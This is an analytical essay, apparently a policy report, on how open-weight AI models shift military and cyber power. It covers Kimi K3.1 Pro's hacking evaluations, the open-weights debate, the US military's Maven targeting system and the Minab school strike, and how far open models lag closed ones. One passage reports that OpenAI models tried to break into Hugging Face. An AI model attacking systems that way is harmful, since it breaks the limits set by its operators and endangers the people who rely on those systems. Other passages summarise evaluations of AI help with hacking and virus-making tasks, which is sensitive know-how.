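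The removal had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model 81 percent, and the older K3 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the skill seems to come from general ability at programming and long tasks, which a company can hardly remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

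Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well on three of them as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network. One company's restraint also does little if another publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, already had an open-weight model that scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test.

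### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

K3's release in July 2026 led US officials to consider acting against Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of technology companies published a letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by early August, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. The letter concedes that open weights carry risks and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that open weights let many teams look for flaws and repair them, and that closed models are not safe by default, because someone may break into the companies that keep them.

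EternalBlue supports that last point, because the NSA had strong reasons to keep it secret and still lost it. If thieves took the weights of a closed model, they might use it without limits while most defenders could not. There is also some evidence that open models help in an emergency. When OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, the company used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

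Dario Amodei, whose company did not sign, replied in a post on Anthropic's website a few days later. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they widen access and competition, but he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where he feared that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, as the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines showed. He wanted governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

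Comparing biology with software helps explain his worry. A software patch is as easy to copy as an exploit, so one good repair can protect millions of computers within days, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected one dose at a time. But an attacker cannot download a biological virus. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard limits are practical skill, laboratory access, materials and equipment, along with the checks that companies make before they sell synthetic DNA. It also argues that closed models can give much of the same written help.

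Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell chips or host open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. To make their case, the signatories would need to show that defenders with open models suffer fewer successful attacks, not just that they find more flaws. They would also need to show that closed models, which helped Mozilla, could not give defenders the same benefit. Their best argument on the second point is that Anthropic chose who got Mythos Preview and was unlikely to include a small hospital or a volunteer programmer.

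Amodei would need to show that publishing a model's weights leads to attacks that would not have happened with closed models or the open ones already available. For biology, he would need evidence that a model helps people complete the laboratory work, not only plan it. The tests he proposes could supply part of this evidence by measuring what a model can do, but they cannot easily show whether defenders will repair their systems before attackers exploit them.

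Some software defenders will probably benefit more than others from freely copied models. Companies like Mozilla, with their own security staff and a way to update millions of machines, can gain a great deal from a strong model. An organization with old equipment and no security staff can use the same model but may be unable to fix the flaws it finds. Such organizations will depend more on the few large suppliers that can find and repair flaws for them, so free weights could increase those suppliers' power.

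### How governments may respond

A group that can shut down a hospital's computers can extort money and frighten people, but it cannot tax or govern them. Such attacks take some power away from the state, though the state may respond by taking more power for itself. After the 2017 attacks, Western governments mostly relied on sanctions and criminal charges against the people they held responsible. These measures did little to change what ordinary citizens could do with software.

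Governments are considering broader measures for AI. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find flaws. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration has considered sanctions on Chinese developers, though because it accused them of copying American models. Amodei's tests would give governments a say over what a company may publish, and he notes that they would be effective only if they were global and included China.

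If model weights that people have already downloaded cause serious harm, officials will have to control something else, such as the next release, the sale and rental of chips, laboratory supplies, or what people do on their own computers. Each of these controls would shift power from the people to the state, even though the original release had dispersed it.

How far governments go will probably depend on how much harm people have suffered. In early modern Europe, siege guns and the new walls began to erase borders between cities only when war threatened nearly all of them. Computer attacks on the scale of NotPetya cost companies billions without leading to emergency rule. But in 2020, many governments closed their borders and ordered people to stay at home because of Covid-19. An engineered virus that spread as widely would give them a reason to do so again, and then to monitor laboratories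 and AI users permanently.

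## How far AI can supply the skills, code and plans that armies need

Unlike a rifle, an AI model can teach skills, write software and draft plans. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets some of what an army needs to use its weapons well. This could weaken large states, whose advantage came more from these skills, code and plans than from the weapons themselves. But models learn mostly from what people have recorded, and much of what armies and arms makers know has never been written down.

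### Why stolen blueprints were not enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the most advanced weapons have become harder to copy, even though information now travels more easily. They compare two cases. In 1906 the British navy commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, yet it matched the new ship within three to five years. In the 1990s China set out to build a stealth fighter to rival the American F-22. It had far better access to foreign technology than Germany had, some of it through computer espionage, but twenty years later its aircraft was still inferior.

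A country copying a weapon first needs absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories and trained people that make foreign knowledge usable. Soviet spies found out how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the First World War, carmakers could switch to making aircraft and tanks with the machines and workers they already had, but modern weapons often need tools and skills that no civilian industry uses.

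The copier also needs tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and cannot fully put into words. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Gilli and Gilli quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States tried to make more of a material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, it found few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. It took the country ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

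Small errors matter because modern weapons have so many parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If each of n components has an independent chance d of a serious defect, the chance that an aircraft has none is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If an aircraft has 300,000 components and one in a million components is defective, 74 percent of aircraft would be sound, but only 5 percent would be if the defect rate were one in 100,000. Real aircraft have backups, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of defects, but it shows how a manufacturer copying the design can be nearly as good as the original maker and still produce much worse aircraft.

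The argument fits some weapons better than others. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) finds it strong for very high-tech systems that draw on a wide range of industries. A mortar or a small drone has fewer parts and tolerates more error, so copying one takes less experience.

### What a model can replace

The table sorts the main complements of a modern force by what current models can do for them.

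| Complement | Role of AI | What the army still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Produces it | Access to the machines that will run it |
| Analysis and translation | Produces it | The images, messages and documents |
| Instruction | Produces it | Equipment and time for practice |
| Staff plans | Produces drafts | Accurate reports, and a commander to choose the aims |
| Weapon design | Speeds it up | Workshops and firing ranges |
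| Maintenance | Speeds it up | Spare parts and mechanics |
| Logistics | Speeds it up | Fuel, vehicles and stocks |
| Chips, energy, factories and explosives | Cannot copy them | The things themselves |
| Territory | Cannot copy it | Bases, and room to retreat or hide |
| Test data | Cannot copy it | Records from trials and combat |

Software may be the most important thing AI can supply to armies. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million. Gilli and Gilli attribute most of the delays in advanced weapons to software engineering, so a model that writes good code eases one of the largest obstacles they describe.

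Some of the information needed to develop weapons comes from tests, such as records of how a missile behaved in a wind tunnel or how a radar performed under enemy jamming. Arms makers keep these records secret, and an AI model cannot work them all out from published physics, so a country without them has to run its own trials. Capable robots might one day do much of the maintenance and factory work, but they would still need materials and energy.

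### Skilled work on a screen and in a laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but in a form that only experts could follow. Dozens of AI agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every logical step. They worked under one researcher and finished in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

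One person with a model can therefore direct expert work that used to need a large team. But Lean automatically rejected every faulty step, so the researcher did not have to find the errors. Some military work has a similar check. A program can test whether new code runs, and Epoch AI's researchers could see whether an attack on Firefox had worked, but no program can confirm that a plan for a river crossing will succeed.

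In biology, written and physical skill can be compared directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices on-screen problems from eight sets of biosecurity tasks. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

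*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in laboratories. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

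Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks. The AI group did better on parts of the work. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered success, to 2.62.

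The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also used models from 2025, and current models are far better. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a group working in secret would first have to build.

The gap between the two studies fits the idea of tacit knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model had already outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. Yet in the laboratory both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows people what to do with their hands. Some of the skill was also less tacit than experts had assumed. More than half of the novices without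 AI kept the cells alive, which scientists usually learn to do from a mentor.

AI should help an army's trainee drone mechanics progress faster through the early stages, but they still need equipment to practise on. AI helps people more when they already have the physical skills but lack the theory, because they can tell when its advice makes no sense.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

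The best-known figures on AI substituting for military staff come from the Maven Smart System, software that the American data company Palantir builds for the US military. It gathers images and other sensor data on one map, marks possible targets, and passes strike requests from the analyst to the commander to the firing unit.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history.

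Much of the saving came from sparing analysts the search for information. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, said in an interview that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software cut the collecting time to almost nothing, each analyst could do up to 33 times as much analysis. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the research institute CSIS, quotes the remark and reports that Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024.

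The hundredfold comparison needs some care because the staff of 2003 were fighting a war, while the 20 soldiers were in an exercise. Probasco also gives no detailed scores, because the system is in use. The 20 soldiers had help from at least 21 software and AI companies, and perhaps as many as 70, which improved the system in 90-day cycles of development and testing. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, the soldiers could ask the developers to fix it.

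A small army that downloads a model does not get the 179 data sources or the engineers. A good coding model could do part of the engineers' work, but somebody still has to connect the model to radios, drones and guns that were never designed to work together. Probasco credits Maven's success to officers who understood combat, AI and government contracts, and to generals who let them change direction. An army that downloads a model still faces this organizational hurdle, which is part of Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory.

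Even the Pentagon had trouble changing models. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, supplied Maven's language abilities. In 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. But according to CSIS, a senior Pentagon official said fitting another model into classified systems took a lot of work. An open-weight model would have freed the military from the supplier's terms, but replacing one model with another would still have taken that work.

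### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. By the end of the first month the total had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

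This speed had not brought victory by late November, when Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the pace and scale of strikes for military success. Former officials said that the software had mostly worked as designed.

One strike on the first day hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) puts the number at more than 170. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an American analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that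 was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the site several times without updating the entry.

Officials and journalists disagree about Maven's share of the blame. Bloomberg reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people working with outdated information. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) describes an unpublished Pentagon review, which reportedly found that old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven contributed to the strike. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*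 (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence. Both statements appear in a Chinese summary of American press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). If both are accurate, each side had left the check to the other. Better software could have helped only if someone had connected the 2019 note to it.

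### Data and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted trouble of this kind in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), where they argue that AI makes people more important in war. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, a decision consists of data about the situation, a prediction that interprets the data, a judgement about the best way to act given one's goals and values, and an action. When machine learning makes prediction easy, an army makes many more predictions. Each one needs data and judgement, so both become more valuable.

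Minab strongly supports their point about data. Because Maven could process a target in minutes, an old database entry was more dangerous than when the work took days. But good data did not require a superpower's satellites. According to the Chinese summary, commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A small state could have bought such images.

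The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Feldstein's question of whether more strikes would win the war calls for a judgement about aims, which nobody had delegated to Maven. But language models now propose courses of action and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about statistical prediction before such models were widely used, and some of the work they reserved for people has since become partly automatic.

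Human judgement can also become more valuable while fewer people exercise it. Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. A cell of 20 would then have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. A mistake by one of the 20 affects far more strikes than a mistake by one of the 2,000 did. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation, but they have little chance to do so in 72 seconds.

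An army may also fail to fund the data and human judgement that AI has made more valuable. If reports about the Pentagon's review are right, the Pentagon had cut the staff who might have caught the error just as it was speeding up the strikes. More AI could partly fix this, since a model can search public records on every proposed target and compare old pictures with new ones. The claim that AI makes good data more valuable therefore holds up well. The claim that it makes human judgement more valuable holds for choosing aims and for unusual cases, but routine checking may not need people for much longer.

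### The scarcest input

Cheap analysis did not give the United States more bombs. When a product needs several inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest one sets the output. If an army has an amount xᵢ of each input, and each unit of output needs aᵢ of it, then

output = the smallest of x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ.

Suppose a missile takes 100 hours of engineering, 20 special chips and one rocket motor. A country has 5,000 hours of engineering, 2,000 chips and 300 motors a year. It has enough hours for 50 missiles, enough chips for 100 and enough motors for 300, so it can make 50 a year. If AI reduces the engineering to 10 hours per missile, the country has enough hours for 500 but still has only enough chips for 100, so a tenfold gain in engineering only doubles the number of missiles it can make.

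The reply to this argument is that AI can help design a missile that needs less of whatever is scarce. If a new design uses five chips instead of 20, the country has enough chips for 400 missiles but only enough motors for 300, so the redesign triples production. To make more, the country has to find a substitute for the motors or build another factory.

Substitution of this kind has changed wars before. When Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in 1914, German chemists made the nitrogen compounds for explosives using nitrogen from the air. The method required enormous high-pressure plants, which Germany could build because it had the world's leading chemical industry. A country without such an industry could not have made the compounds this way, even with the formula.

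Instead of copying an expensive weapon, a weaker state can also build a cheap one to defeat it. Interviewing Mauro Gilli, Gady (2019) compared the cost of an American aircraft carrier, $13 billion, with that of anti-ship missiles, a few hundred thousand to a little over a million dollars each. Gilli agreed that such countermeasures are often much cheaper, but pointed out that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, which suggested it did not think missiles were enough. He also said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded. Russia and Ukraine have since used cheap drones in enormous numbers, so it was a mistake to judge the spread of military power mainly by who could copy the best aircraft.

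There is some direct evidence that AI can improve technical methods. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether GPT-5 could make a standard method of copying DNA more efficient. Over several rounds of laboratory experiments, the model introduced a new mechanism. Results like this suggest that Gilli and Gilli drew the limit too strictly when they wrote in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition. But GPT-5 needed the results of each round to plan the next. A weapon designer would similarly need test firings, which take more time, money and space than experiments on DNA.

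The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest over months, when factories and stocks are mostly fixed. Over several years a country can change its designs and build new plants, and AI can help with both. But larger states can do the same, and they have more laboratories and firing ranges to test a model's output.

### Two states with the same model

In a hypothetical case, a small state and a large one both download the same open-weight model. Before any strike, each has to find a target, check it and have a weapon ready. The model makes the staff who check targets ten times as productive and changes nothing else. The figures below are invented and show monthly capacity.

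| | Small state before | Small state after | Large state before | Large state after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets its sensors can find | 80 | 80 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Targets its staff can check | 50 | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Weapons available | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Strikes possible | 50 | 80 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The small state no longer lacks staff, but it can make only 80 strikes because it cannot find more targets. The large state runs out of weapons after 3,000 strikes. The large state's lead falls slightly as a ratio, from 40:1 to 37.5:1, but grows in absolute terms from 1,950 strikes to 2,920. If the small state buys commercial satellite images and can find 150 targets, it can make 100 strikes before it runs out of weapons, and the ratio falls to 30:1.

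The result depends on which state was short of skilled people. If the large state already had enough staff to check 3,000 targets, the model would have given it no extra strikes, and its lead would have fallen from 60:1 to 37.5:1. Large states may often be in this position, since rich states have long been able to afford staff colleges, translators and programmers. The small state gains most where it lacked only skill. With the model, it can translate a foreign manual, train radio operators, write software for its drones or plan an evacuation almost as well as its rival, though the large state can run more copies of the model.

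Large states still have the advantage in weapons, satellites, chips and test data. In most wars their territory also helps them, because they can lose a province and keep fighting. But a small state defending its own land often has better data than the invader, because its people know which bridges will carry a tank and which buildings are schools.

A defender may not need nearly as many strikes as the attacker. After the United States struck 13,000 targets in one month, Iran could still keep most tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz, because shipowners stay away once the risk is high enough. If 70 strikes a month were enough to close a strait, the small state in the example would gain that ability by going from 50 to 80 strikes, even though the large state could still strike more than 37 times as often.

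## How fast progress changes the value of a copied model

An army that downloads an open-weight model may face a rival with a newer, closed one. The open model is usually only a few months behind, whereas Germany took three to five years to match the *Dreadnought*, and China's stealth fighter was still inferior after twenty years. Even a short lag can matter, though, because its effect depends on how much the leader improves in the meantime, and AI models improve much faster than battleships or aircraft did.

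### What a lag of six months is worth

Suppose that useful capability doubles every d months and that the copy is L months behind the leader's model. The leader's advantage is then

2^(L/d).

If L is 6 months, the leader's model is 1.4 times as capable when capability doubles every 12 months, twice as capable when it doubles every 6, and four times as capable when it doubles every 3. Suppose, by comparison, that the fighting power of battleships doubled every ten years. A navy four years behind would then have faced ships only 1.3 times as powerful as its own.

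The value of d depends on how one measures capability. METR uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon doubled every seven months in METR's original estimate and about every 3.5 months among more recent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. With these figures, the formula gives 1.74, so when the best open-weight model can handle a seven-hour task, the best closed model can handle one of about twelve hours.

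The figures for hacking are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks. The study found that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so closed models had about twice the time horizon.

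Steady doubling is a simplification. Progress comes in jumps, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful to an army. A staff that only needs two-hour jobs done gains little from a model that can work for twelve hours. The formula is more reliable for comparing cases, because only the ratio of the lag L to the doubling time d matters. A six-month lag when capability doubles every six months is as bad as a ten-year lag when it doubles every ten years.

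A better model matters most in contests. In the earlier formula for the chance of winning, x/(x + y), each side's effort can be measured as its computing power multiplied by the capability of its model. If both sides have the same computing power, the side with a model twice as capable wins two times in three, and the side with a model four times as capable wins four times in five. These are large advantages, but a thousandfold difference in computing power would outweigh them. The lag therefore matters most between rivals of similar size, such as two great powers or two neighbouring states.

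### How far behind open-weight models are

The broadest measurement, by Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Epoch AI compared the models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between GPT-5, which scores 150, and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

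These numbers seem to conflict with another Epoch AI finding, that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap should take about seven months to close.

This is partly because the frontier moved unusually fast in the period Epoch AI studied. The best score rose 6.6 points between December 11, 2025 and April 23, 2026, or about 18 points a year. At that pace, a rise of eight points takes a little over five months.

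The rest comes largely from how Epoch AI defined catching up. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of recalculations. An open-weight model can therefore count as level with a closed model that is probably somewhat better. Under a stricter rule that the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI also revised the index between the two analyses, so the points are not exactly comparable.

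Open-weight models have come closer to closed ones since then, at least when newly released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index from Artificial Analysis. He counted the days between the first public closed model to reach a score and the release of open weights that matched it. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. American open-weight models lag further. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on December 1, 2026.

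A downloaded model falls further behind the frontier every day. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A user can reduce the lag by downloading each better release as it appears, but keeping the same copy for two years adds two years to the lag.

### The lag in hacking

The lag in a particular skill can differ from the average. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

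The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, including finding flaws, breaking into websites and defeating encryption. Eighteen were suitable for technical people with little security experience, and eight would normally require a security expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

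The longer figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With 100 million tokens per run and ten runs per model, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also had no human defenders, so the results are little guide to how either model would do against a well-protected target.

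Two other groups found a similar or larger gap. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, the newer GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

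AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Later tests suggest that they did. The weights of K3.1 Pro came out five months after Mythos 5, the closed model it matched, and AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same. Defenders with access to closed models therefore get a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

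### Why the true gap is probably larger

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers have not seen. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. An army's own problems resemble a private benchmark because nobody has trained a model on them, so a copy may perform worse for an army than its public scores suggest. The lag also varies with the type of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

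The choice of benchmarks also affects comparisons over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that no fixed set can fairly measure models from every era. On an old test, for example, most current models score near the top, so the gap between them seems to vanish. This is a reason for caution about long-run trends in the lag, including the apparent narrowing since DeepSeek-R1.

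None of these measurements includes models that a developer has trained but not released. If a developer uses a model privately for P months before releasing it, the real lag behind that developer is L + P. If L is four months, P is three months and the doubling time is six months, the developer's advantage rises from a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Outsiders rarely know P, so a government that plans around the public lag could underestimate the leading company, or a rival government that works with it.

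### Cheaper for everyone, better for the leader

Even without open weights, old capabilities would spread, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so those who already spend the most move further ahead.

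A simple example shows both effects. Suppose that performance rises by one level for every tenfold increase in effective computing, and that better chips and methods let each dollar buy ten times as much effective computing every two years. A company that spends $1 billion on training reaches level 9 today, and a university that spends $10 million reaches level 7. In four years the university will reach level 9, but the company will be at level 11. Access to level 9 will have spread, but the gap will still be two levels. If the company has also raised its budget to $10 billion, it will be at level 12, three levels ahead.

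Large developers have increased their budgets much faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Large developers also keep improved methods to themselves. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost none of those details for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the leaders to gain more from progress than the simple model implies.

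The price of a fixed capability has fallen very quickly. Training a program to recognize the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. The company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original cost after two years, or about a third of the cost each year. Better hardware and better methods can explain such rates. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and improved methods for image recognition halved the computing needed every nine months. Together they cut the cost in one year by a factor of

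2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6.

At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $2.2 million to train in 2026. But the rate for methods comes from image recognition and may differ for language models.

Using a fixed level of ability gets cheaper too. On the hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which came out four months later. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. These figures use the developers' list prices, so some of the difference may reflect different profit margins. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year, so people who can't afford a server full of accelerators can then get that level of ability at home.

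Published weights greatly speed up the access effect. In the example above, the university waits four years until it can afford to train a level 9 model. If another developer publishes one after six months, the university can simply download it. This disperses power among states and firms, but the performance effect remains, so the best-funded developers still reach each new capability first.

### When AI speeds up AI research

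The leaders can also use their models to build the next ones. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

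METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

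When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been pulling ahead, but METR offered two other explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The public cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated reason was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is the real reason, Anthropic considers its research methods part of its lead, and publishing a model's weights would not reveal those methods.

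Faster progress makes a given lag a bigger disadvantage. Doubling the pace halves the doubling time, d, which squares the leader's advantage. If the lag is six months and the doubling time falls from six months to three, the advantage grows from a factor of 2 to 4. The followers have to double their pace to keep the lag at six months. If they stay at the old pace, then over the next year they make one year's worth of progress at that pace and the leader makes two. Its lead grows from six months' worth of progress to eighteen, and its advantage from 2 to 8.

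The lead could grow even faster if each better model speeds up research on the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the prospect very seriously but acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong, bottlenecks may still appear, or companies may stop or be made to stop.

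When AI progress is fast, a copied model is a poor substitute for the leader's newest one. A follower can use open weights to speed up its own research, but it would be working with an older model and usually fewer chips. The leader can also restrict its best model to its own researchers. Power would then concentrate in one or a few companies, and in any government able to direct them.

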